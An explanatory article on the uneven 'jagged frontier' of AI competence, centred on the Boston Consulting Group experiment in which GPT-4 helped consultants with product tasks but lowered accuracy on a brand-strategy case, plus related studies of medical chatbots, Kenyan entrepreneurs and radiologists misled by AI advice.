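# Delegating Outside the Jagged Frontier of AI Competence

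## What the jagged frontier is

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do well and the tasks they do badly. It is called jagged because it does not follow how hard people judge tasks to be. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each of which a player could win in one move. The page needed a board with pieces that a mouse can drag, and three legal positions. To someone who plays chess and writes a little code, these look about equally hard, and a novice programmer would probably worry more about the board. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code for the board but could not reliably produce the positions. In one position, it is White's turn to move while Black's king is already in check, which the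 rules of chess do not allow.

The AI systems are mostly large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now delegate a lot of ordinary work to them, but someone who delegates the wrong task can get a worse result than they would have working alone.

### Delegation and the two sides of the frontier

Delegation means giving all or part of a task to an AI system and using the result. Examples include asking a chatbot for a draft and sending it with light edits, or having it check the sums in a budget.

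Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, place a task inside the frontier if AI help improves a person's result on it, and outside if AI help makes the result worse. The comparison is with the unaided baseline, which is how well the same kind of person does the task without AI. In their experiment, management consultants with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 were less likely than colleagues without it to solve a problem chosen to lie outside the frontier.

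This definition ties the frontier to a particular model at a particular date, and also to a particular kind of person. Suppose an AI system gets a certain type of tax question right six times in ten. Copying its answers helps a newcomer who gets four in ten right alone, but hurts a specialist who gets nine in ten right. The task is therefore inside the frontier for the newcomer and outside it for the specialist. A task can also be inside the frontier when the AI is no better at it than the person. Someone naming a shop can benefit from a system whose suggestions are mostly bad, because spotting a good one takes seconds.

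Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output when one's own work would have been better. Under-reliance is rejecting AI output, or never asking for it, when it would have been better than one's own work.

### Three comparisons

"Does AI help?" can mean three different things, and the answers often conflict. The invented numbers below illustrate this with the percentage of cases that come out right when a person works alone, when an AI system works alone, and when the two work together, followed by the gap between the joint result and each possible benchmark.

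| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gap to person alone | Gap to AI alone | Gap to the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 60 | 90 | 80 | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Find a clause that contradicts an annex | 80 | 50 | 65 | −15 | +15 | −15 |
| Estimate what the contract will cost | 70 | 70 | 78 | +8 | +8 | +8 |

The person should use the AI for the summary, since they score 20 points higher with it than without it. Their employer might notice in the next column that the AI scores another 10 points higher working alone. The person loses those 10 points through under-reliance, by overriding summaries that were fine.

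The second row is the dangerous one. The person with AI beats the AI alone by 15 points, so a firm that looked only at that gap would conclude that its human reviewer was adding value. The reviewer does improve on the AI's results, but using the AI also lowers the reviewer's own performance by 15 points, which the firm can't discover without measuring how the reviewer does unaided.

The last column is the strictest test because a person can pass it only by judging when to trust the AI. Someone who chose at random between their own answer and the AI's would average 75, 65 and 70 on the three tasks, never more than the better of the two alone. Scoring 78 on the third task takes some ability to recognize when the AI is right and when it isn't.

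"Did worse with AI" here always means worse than the person working alone, the first of the three gaps. This is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot for a task, and the definition of inside and outside the frontier is based on it.

### Where the term comes from

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, trace the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in 1988 that machines could outdo people at some tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. Moravec's paradox is that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation while low-level perception takes a lot. Language models showed a similar unevenness. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could handle complex language tasks after a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

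The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which went online on 18 September 2023. *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026. The paper's central claim was that AI can do some tasks easily but can't do others that seem similarly difficult.

The term "jagged intelligence" appeared ten months after the working paper. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reconstructs the social media exchange that introduced it. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, offered the term as his own coinage for models that solve complex mathematical problems but fail at "some very dumb problems". His example was a model that could not identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the working paper, replied that he and his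 colleagues had called this the jagged frontier the year before. Karpathy answered that he now doubted himself and might have come across it. O'Toole concludes that the paper probably inspired the coinage, which seems fair, though Karpathy acknowledged only that it was possible.

The two phrases have since come to be used almost interchangeably, but they describe different things. Karpathy's is about what a model gets right or wrong by itself, while the frontier of Dell'Acqua and colleagues is about people working with a model. A task can therefore move from one side of that frontier to the other without any change in the model, as with the newcomer and the tax specialist.

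### Jagged compared with what?

An AI system's abilities are jagged when they are uneven in ways people don't expect, and people base their expectations on what humans can do. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always tell which of two decimals is bigger, so an observer who watches a system do calculus assumes it can compare decimals too. A pocket calculator is also uneven, since it multiplies faster than any human and can do almost nothing else, but nobody finds it confusing because people don't expect it to do more.

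Karpathy's description already implied that jaggedness is relative to human ability. As quoted in the Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), he says some things work extremely well "by human standards" and others fail catastrophically "by human standards". Morris and colleagues say explicitly that jaggedness is "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Because people are uneven too, they compare models with the average of a large group, either of ordinary adults or of experts. A model with the same peaks and valleys as that group counts as smooth, and so does a model that is worse than people by the same margin at everything. Their proposed jaggedness index, which measures the spread of a model's scores relative to human ones, would be zero for the second model.

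Models also differ from one another, so there is more than one frontier at any given time. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test set of roughly 100 software engineering tasks that experts wrote for unfamiliar codebases, the two leading models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their task-by-task scores correlated at only 0.42, where 1 would mean that the same tasks were hard for both. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six.

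The same results suggest that the frontier is blurry. Of 699 model-task pairings across seven models, only 26 earned full marks on every run and only 14 earned nothing on every run. Some of the other scores reflect partial credit for partly correct work, but a model can also do a task properly on one attempt and get it wrong on the next.

Some apparent jaggedness comes from people using different products. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy describes one camp that formed its opinion on the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, which make silly mistakes, and another that uses the newest models inside capable software. Each camp is describing a real frontier, but for a different product.

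### Why the capabilities are uneven

Training data covers some abilities far better than others. Mineault and colleagues argue that progress concentrates where data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Text on the internet records people's conclusions much more than the steps that led to them, such as noticing a mistake, dropping a bad plan, or checking that what they built does its job. In the chess case, one coding tool had already loaded a chess library that could have tested whether each position was legal, but it did not use the library for that and kept the same approach after repeated failures. Mineault and colleagues interpret this as a missing habit of self-monitoring. Their paper is a research proposal, and nobody has yet trained a large model on the missing data to see whether its weak abilities improve.

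The idea is hard to test in a commercial model because outsiders rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs or whether the model carries them out. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, a 2026 experiment, avoids this problem by training small neural networks on a task with two known layers. The first layer adds up records on a board into five sums, and the second depends on those sums. Networks that learned the second layer also learned the first, but unevenly. On naturally occurring inputs their predictions were almost perfect, with an error more than thirty times smaller than the study's threshold for success. On specially constructed inputs the same networks put up to a quarter of the probability in the wrong place, and they tended to misread sums close to a cutoff between categories. The unevenly learned sums explained only part of the failures. A sub-skill can therefore be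 good enough for nearly every case in training and still have gaps that an average score will not show.

Developers then add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best where a computer can do the scoring, for example by running a program's tests or checking a proof. There is no such check for whether a memo will persuade the finance director. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on automatically verifiable rewards may increase jaggedness because it improves a model at particular tasks, but they present no data and offer this as a possibility to measure.

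Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, explains why the area where AI's work can be checked does not spread to cover everything. A famous mathematical conjecture comes with a specification that mathematicians have audited for decades. Most work has no such specification, and writing one takes a person who knows both the field and how to write exact specifications. This can take more work than doing the job itself. Kruer's example is processor design, where projects anecdotally have about three engineers specifying and validating for every one designing. Kruer also makes the much stronger claim that models fail at even small variations on what they trained on, but the argument about specifications doesn't depend on it.

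The frontier's shape also depends on what developers choose to work on. Mollick observes in *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, and that mathematical ability improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier. A system may therefore be weak at a task because the weakness is hard to fix, or only because no laboratory has worked on it yet, and the two cases look the same from outside.

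The remaining cause is that a model may lack a file, a permission or a memory of last week, which has little to do with its skill. Mollick's example is a project that used GPT-4.1 to redo an issue of Cochrane reviews, the rigorous summaries of medical evidence. The system screened over 146,000 citations and reproduced twelve reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve years, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them. The system could do the hard steps but not these easy ones, which a change of access could bring inside the frontier without any retraining.

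AI competence is uneven across ordinary office work. *ShellBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, on 100 everyday jobs. According to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, the agents get short requests and a realistic clutter of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of the tasks.

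### Proofs and coffee mugs

The contrast had widened by the end of 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof, made with AI, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind the same month, contrasts that result with a question about a picture of coffee mugs. The question asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and several companies' models get it wrong. Another question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

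The exam has 544 such prompts, in groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required every attempt at every variant in a group to be right, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text, which fits Moravec's paradox.

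Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models made a mistake on it in four tries in May or June 2026. The exam therefore samples questions near known weak spots, and these figures don't measure how often AI fails at simple things in general.

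## The experiment with 758 consultants

Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions tests models by themselves, but the harm from a model's mistake depends on what people do with its answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured that in the spring of 2023 with consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm. Consultants who used GPT-4 to develop a product did better work than colleagues without it. Others used it on a strategy question and got it wrong more often than colleagues without it, most of whom answered correctly.

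### Who took part and what they did

BCG's chief executive emailed all of the firm's individual contributors, the consultants who don't manage others, to ask for volunteers. Of the 852 people who answered an enrolment survey, 758 completed the experiment, about 7% of the firm's individual contributors. Each set aside five consecutive hours in May or June 2023.

The researchers put 385 consultants in a product development arm and 373 in a business problem-solving arm. Nobody did both. In each arm everyone began with a baseline task, without AI, that closely resembled the main task, so the researchers could measure how well each person worked unaided. For the main task they assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

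- no AI
- GPT-4
- GPT-4 plus a prompting overview, a set of videos and documents on how to get good results from it

They balanced the groups by gender, office location, native language, time at the firm and openness to new technology.

Every consultant with AI access used GPT-4 as OpenAI offered it at the end of April 2023, on default settings. It was the most capable model at the time, and newer ones may solve cases that it could not. The consultants used it through a BCG platform that worked like ChatGPT and recorded every prompt and reply. Of those with access, 97.6% used it at least once during the main task.

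The consultants had reasons to try hard. Anyone who made an honest effort earned a recognition that counted towards the annual bonus, and the bottom 5% of performers lost it. BCG told supervisors who was in the top 20%. Working fast earned nothing extra, because BCG doesn't consider how long work takes in its appraisals if it meets the deadline.

BCG's senior staff designed the tasks with the researchers, the firm collected the data, and three of the paper's nine authors worked there. Dell'Acqua and colleagues disclosed in the 2023 working paper that a fourth author, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, was advising BCG on AI strategy. BCG also advises clients on adopting AI, so it benefits from a finding that AI brings large gains to firms that use it carefully. That interest could have affected the choice of tasks, but it was unlikely to affect the scores, because consultants were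 randomly assigned to conditions and graders did not know who had used AI.

### The tasks where GPT-4 helped

The consultants in the product arm had 90 minutes for 18 linked tasks, from brainstorming at least ten shoe ideas for a neglected market to writing a press release. The researchers had confirmed in pretests that GPT-4 gave useful output on this kind of work from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the average was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview, an average gain of about 32%. Shoe design specialists regraded all 18 tasks and found slightly larger gains. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's D3 Institute, reports an improvement of 31% for people in the lower half on the baseline task and 11% for those in the upper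 half. Both figures compare people with their own baseline scores, so part of the difference is probably regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one task tend to score nearer the average on the next, with or without AI.

### The brand case

For the other arm, the researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would do badly unless someone guided it. They started from the business cases that BCG uses in job interviews and chose one after several rounds of pretesting.

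The case concerns Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial data for the brands and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had to write a note of 500 to 750 words to the chief executive, Harold Van Muylders, explaining which brand he should choose if he could invest in only one to increase revenue. The note also had to propose creative ways to improve that brand. Consultants had an hour but could hand in early.

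The baseline task had used the same company and the same kind of material, but asked whether to focus on sales through the company's own stores, franchises or website. A sample answer in that task's grading guide draws on the interviews, citing the head of finance's point that bigger stores mean higher rents and staff costs. So the consultants had already practised reading Kleding's figures alongside its managers' comments when they reached the brand question.

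In the brand case, the spreadsheet looked complete enough to rank the three brands without the interviews, but details in the interviews changed how to read the figures, and a consultant who considered them would choose a different brand. In a hypothetical example, a spreadsheet might show one brand growing fastest while a manager mentions in passing that most of the growth came from a contract that has since ended.

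GPT-4 tended to go wrong at this step, even when it had the instructions, the data and the interviews. The system that redid the Cochrane reviews, by contrast, failed because it lacked access to certain files. According to BCG, the designers made the case complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Consultants could still get it right by working through the material themselves or by pushing GPT-4 to reason through the problem.

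The researchers scored the notes for correctness and coherence. For correctness, BCG consultants marked whether each note recommended the right brand. GPT-4 also marked the notes and agreed with the human graders more than 97% of the time. For coherence, a group of BCG consultants who had not taken part and a group of business school students rated from 1 to 10 how clear, well argued and persuasive each note was. The researchers did not tell these raters which brand was right.

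### Results

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 37 min 40 s | 30 min 53 s | 26 min 11 s |
| Coherence of the note, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Both AI groups did worse than the control group at choosing the brand, and the differences stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes. Across the two AI groups, about 159 of 244 consultants chose correctly, compared with about 206 if they had done as well as the control group. Access to GPT-4 therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 47, or roughly one for every five people who had it.

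About two thirds of the consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, even though the designers had built the case so that the model would get it wrong on its first attempt. These consultants must have corrected GPT-4, guided it or solved the case without it. As with the contradictory contract clause, the harm appears only in comparison with people who had no AI.

According to BCG, even the consultants with the highest baseline scores did 17% worse on the brand case with GPT-4 than without it.

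The consultants with AI also finished sooner, by nearly 7 minutes with GPT-4 alone and by 11 and a half minutes with the overview. The overview group used an average of 26 minutes of the hour allowed. The firm gave no credit for speed, although finishing early let people move on to the next part of a five-hour session. Some of the time saved was presumably time the control group spent on the interviews, but the published results do not break down time by activity.

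GPT-4 made the analysis in the 750-word notes less accurate but the writing more coherent. Average coherence scores were 17.9% higher with GPT-4 alone and 25.1% higher with GPT-4 and the overview. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected something like this because they considered the task's persuasive writing to be inside the frontier.

AI also raised the scores of notes that recommended the wrong brand. Wrong notes by consultants without AI averaged 5.33. After adjustment for baseline scores and background, GPT-4 added about 1.8 points, and GPT-4 with the overview added about 1.4. A typical wrong note written with AI would therefore score around 7, above the 5.95 average for correct notes written without it. An executive choosing between the two by the quality of the writing would probably follow the wrong advice.

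This last comparison is weaker than the others because only 20 consultants without AI got the brand wrong. Also, many of the consultants who got it wrong with GPT-4 would have been right alone, and such people may write better notes anyway. The overall increase in coherence does not have this problem, since it compares whole, randomly assigned groups.

### Nineteen points, not 19%

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write in the journal article's abstract that consultants with AI were "19% less likely to produce correct solutions". The correct figure is 19 percentage points, as they write in the article's discussion section and in the working paper's abstract.

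Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, and with it 65.2% did, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. Dividing that difference by the starting value of 84.5% gives a percentage decrease of 22.8%, so consultants with AI were about 23% less likely to be right. If they had been 19% less likely, about 68% of them would have chosen the right brand.

BCG used the relative figure in its own report, and the press repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote that people who used GPT-4 to solve business problems "actually performed 23% worse". The figure is correct, but the wording wrongly suggests that each consultant's work was about a quarter worse. The 23% is the relative drop in the share of consultants who picked the right brand, and graders liked the GPT-4 users' notes more. "Business problems" is also too broad a description of one case about one clothing company.

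The error rate was more than twice as high with AI: 34.8% of consultants using it recommended the wrong brand, compared with 15.5% of those working without it. This is probably the most useful way to state the result for someone deciding how much checking to build into a process.

### The prompting overview

BCG describes the training overview as a crash course of about 30 minutes. Trainers told participants about good practice, showed them an example and had them try GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just finished. In the problem-solving arm, trainers also showed participants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for this sort of task.

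The consultants who took the course chose the right brand 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 without the course. The difference has a p-value of 0.08, which means that if the course had no effect, a gap at least this big would turn up in about 8 of every 100 such experiments. Researchers usually want fewer than 5. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from the course helping by about 1 percentage point to its hurting by about 22. It is reasonable to suspect that the course made people worse, but a repeat experiment is needed to test this.

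It is much safer to conclude that the course failed to protect the trained group, which was 24.5 points below the control group, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The trained group had heard a specific warning about this kind of task minutes or hours earlier, but still made errors far more often than people without the tool.

Explanations for why a course might backfire are conjecture. BCG suggests that people who had just been trained were overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Another possibility, based on results in the working paper, is that the training encouraged copying. In the product arm, where consultants worked on shoe ideas, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured how much of GPT-4's text each consultant kept in the submitted answers. Most kept nearly all of it, the trained consultants kept even more, and those who kept more scored higher. If the course encouraged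 the same habit in the problem-solving arm, it would have done harm there, and the trained group's shorter working time fits that explanation. But the researchers published this measure only for the product arm, so it doesn't show how much the consultants copied in the brand case.

### From working paper to journal article

Most of the commentary on this experiment dates from 2023 and uses the numbers in the working paper. When the paper came out, Mollick warned readers of One Useful Thing that it might contain errors and that peer reviewers had not yet examined it. The results for the brand case did not change during review, but the gains in the product arm shrank.

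| | Working paper, September 2023 | Journal article, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain in the product arm | More than 40% | About 32% |
| Human grades per answer in the product arm | Two | Three |
| Gain for the lower and upper halves by baseline score | 43% and 17% | 31% and 11% |
| Right answers in the brand case | 84.5%, 70% and 60% | 84.5%, 70.6% and 60% |
| Gap in the abstract | 19 percentage points | 19% |
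| Name of the 1-to-10 score for notes | Recommendation quality | Subjective coherence quality |
| Description of the study | Two experiments | One experiment with two arms |

The gain in quality shrank mainly because people without AI received higher scores in the new grading. Their average rose from 4.10 to 4.38, and the advantage from using GPT-4 fell from between 1.6 and 1.7 points to between 1.3 and 1.5. The direction and rough size of the result stayed the same, but the researchers have replaced the "40% better" figure.

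The notes' score measured how well people had argued their case, so its new name is an improvement. In the working paper, the researchers called it "recommendation quality" and reported that it rose with AI whether or not the recommendation was correct, so advice to invest in the wrong brand could count as high quality.

The two versions also describe the brand case differently. In 2023 the researchers wrote that they had designed it "so that GPT-4 would make an error". In the article they write that doing it well with GPT-4 required human interaction and guidance. The earlier wording is blunter about how they selected the task, which matters when generalising from the result.

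### Is the result built in?

The experiment can sound circular, because the researchers found a question GPT-4 got wrong, gave people GPT-4, and discovered that more of them got it wrong.

GPT-4's failure did not force the consultants to fail. They had the spreadsheet, the interviews and an hour, and about 85% of the control group solved the case with nothing more. People who can ignore bad advice should do no worse for receiving it, so the 19-point drop comes from how the consultants treated the advice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also note that performance fell even though participants "did not need to rely on AI's output to complete the task".

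The consultants may not have felt free to ignore the AI. Their employer had recruited them by email for a study of AI, given them a special platform, and tied the outcome to their bonuses. The researchers contrast voluntary use with their own setting, where they say use was strongly encouraged. Some consultants may have relied on GPT-4 because they thought that was the point of the exercise, which would make the measured harm larger than among people who choose to use a chatbot. But many employers also encourage staff to use AI, and for them the setting is realistic.

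The researchers attribute the loss to over-reliance, and Harvard's D3 Institute explicitly identifies it as the cause. The experiment supports this indirectly. The control group's success shows that the case was not too hard, and the consultants with AI spent less time on it. Many participants also told BCG staff informally that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing, but these were recollections from people who had just learned, or guessed, what the study was about. Follow-up work on the chat logs is better evidence. The researchers report in Fortune (2026) that consultants who kept control of the analysis were right most often, and MIT Sloan describes a related study of how GPT-4 responded when consultants challenged it.

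### Who and what the result covers

The participants were early in their careers, with an average of up to four years' work experience according to BCG, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that more experienced managers might behave differently. Experience does seem to matter in the brand case, where consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than otherwise similar colleagues who had been there longer. That estimate pools people with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 misled newcomers more than others. A senior partner might notice the clue in the interviews at once, or might be more used to accepting a junior's summary without reading the interviews.

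The consultants were also volunteers. People who sign up for a five-hour experiment on AI are likely to be more curious about it than their colleagues, and perhaps more willing to trust it.

The researchers offer two pieces of evidence that consulting is not a special case. They surveyed 11 BCG managing directors and partners, who agreed that the skills in the tasks matter for hiring and promotion. They also used United States occupational data to compare management consulting with 334 other occupations that usually require at least a bachelor's degree, and found that the mix of activities in a consultant's job was unremarkable. Both checks make a fairly persuasive case that the tasks resemble real work, but they don't test whether other professionals would trust GPT-4 as much as the consultants did.

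The setting was artificial in ways that could have made the harm look larger or smaller. On a real project, colleagues and a manager would read a consultant's note before the client did, and one of them might catch the mistake. But the coherence scores suggest that a reader who didn't have the interviews might prefer the wrong note. Real strategy questions also rarely have one correct answer. The researchers needed one to measure errors, which made the task less realistic. They add that their results apply best to workplaces that reward quality within a deadline. Where pay depends on speed, as in a call centre, people might rely on AI more.

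Before running the experiment, the researchers preregistered a plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, that set out the design, conditions, outcomes and main analyses. Such plans stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives an exciting result. In an endnote, Dell'Acqua and colleagues disclose that the plan did not contain the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. The plan therefore protects the comparison between groups with and without AI, but not the interpretation. Outsiders can't use it to confirm that the researchers had labelled the brand case "outside" before they saw the results, but the researchers' account of the pretests and BCG's separate description of how the designers built the case make it likely that they had. The size of the effect is another reason not to worry much about the numbers themselves.

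The missing frame matters more for the larger claim, that AI helps and harms on tasks of similar difficulty within the same person's workflow. The researchers designed the two arms to be comparably complex, but that comparability is their own judgement. The arms also differed in subject, format and scoring, and no consultant did both, so the experiment did not observe anyone on both sides of the frontier. The closest evidence is the brand note, where the same person got better prose and a worse answer from the same session.

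The experiment's largest gap is that it included only one task outside the frontier. The researchers call this an inherent limitation, but reply that even one complex problem beyond AI's reach can lower overall performance if people rely on AI too much. That is a fair point about how much harm a single mistake can do, but it doesn't show how often consultants meet such problems. The researchers picked 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do and one that it could not, rather than drawing tasks at random from a consultant's work, so neither the 18-to-1 ratio nor the average across the two arms is evidence about a normal week.

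The working paper contains one hint, left out of the published discussion, about how common tasks outside the frontier were. Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was so capable that it was difficult to design a task on which skilled consultants would consistently beat it. This doesn't show that outside tasks were already rare, even in consulting, because the researchers were looking for a task with one right answer that most consultants could solve in an hour and that GPT-4 would get wrong reliably enough to build an experiment on. Tasks where GPT-4 was only somewhat worse than a consultant, or wrong only some of the time, could have been outside the frontier without meeting that standard.

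## Other experiments in which AI help lowered performance

The consultants lost accuracy on a single case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Trials with members of the public, small business owners and doctors give a better idea of how far that result extends.

Most experiments on AI at work find a benefit. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports that productivity rose by 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and by 15% to 30% in field experiments, where people use AI in their ordinary work. But more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and results on messier problems are more mixed.

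### Medical questions from the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that people did worse with AI, even though the researchers had not designed the experiment to make the AI fail. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a response as if they were at home with the problem, and name the conditions they had in mind.

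The researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew, so the experiment compared chatbots with the methods they probably replace.

Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, to see how they performed without a member of the public in between.

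| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in a participant's chat with the model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users' rate was one third, the control group's was about 47%. The control group was also better at identifying serious "red flag" conditions.

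Some of the loss happened because users gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's opening message left out information that the model needed, though seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

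More of the loss happened when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have worked almost as well, so users had very little ability to tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

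The groups did not differ significantly, however, in how often they chose the right response to the symptoms. About 43% of participants did so overall, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. For a real patient, choosing the right response matters more than naming the condition, so the result is less alarming than the figures on naming conditions suggest. The participants were also reading about symptoms they did not have, and a person in pain might describe their symptoms more fully.

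Still, naming the condition was outside the frontier for these participants, even though each model could do it alone more than nine times in ten. The models in this trial are now old, but a model with more medical knowledge would still lack the symptoms that users left out. Tests of the models alone did not reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues gave them 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where people using it scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients didn't work either, because the simulated patients did better than the real people and their results only weakly matched those of the real people.

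### Business advice in Kenya

A shop owner deciding whether to cut prices may never learn what the best decision was, whereas a medical scenario has a right answer. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month field experiment that gave randomly selected Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business assistant and measured its effect on revenues and profits. Drafts of the paper give a sample of 640 entrepreneurs, but a later summary from the HBS AI Institute (formerly Harvard's D3 Institute) gives a figure of over 300.

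Otis and colleagues could not rule out an average effect of zero in the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In the working paper, they found that entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained just over 15% from the assistant, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse with it. The 8% is a rough figure because estimates for subgroups are less precise than estimates for a whole sample.

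The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. Suppose the assistant suggests a discount, a new supplier and more advertising to two shopkeepers. One knows that her margins are too thin for a discount and calls the supplier. The other cuts his prices and loses money on every sale. None of the suggestions is wrong in itself, and someone grading the chat logs would give both conversations the same mark.

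In BCG's product development task, by contrast, the weaker consultants gained the most, but they could submit GPT-4's text nearly unchanged. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had to judge the advice and then act on it, and the weaker ones were apparently worse at both.

### Doctors with good and bad advice

Trials with doctors have often found that AI help didn't change their performance. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to GPT-4 and their usual resources had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with the usual resources alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points above the control group, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the benefit it could have given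 them.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In another radiology study it cites, AI helped some readers and made others worse, and it was hard to predict which readers would benefit.

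An average of this kind mixes cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. To study the errors separately, researchers can wait for a model to make mistakes or plant mistakes themselves. Planting them lets researchers choose how many errors to include and in which cases. They can also compare how doctors do with correct and incorrect advice, so any difference in the results comes from the advice.

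The best-known example is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each image they saw a grade written by the researchers, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten grades were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

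| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

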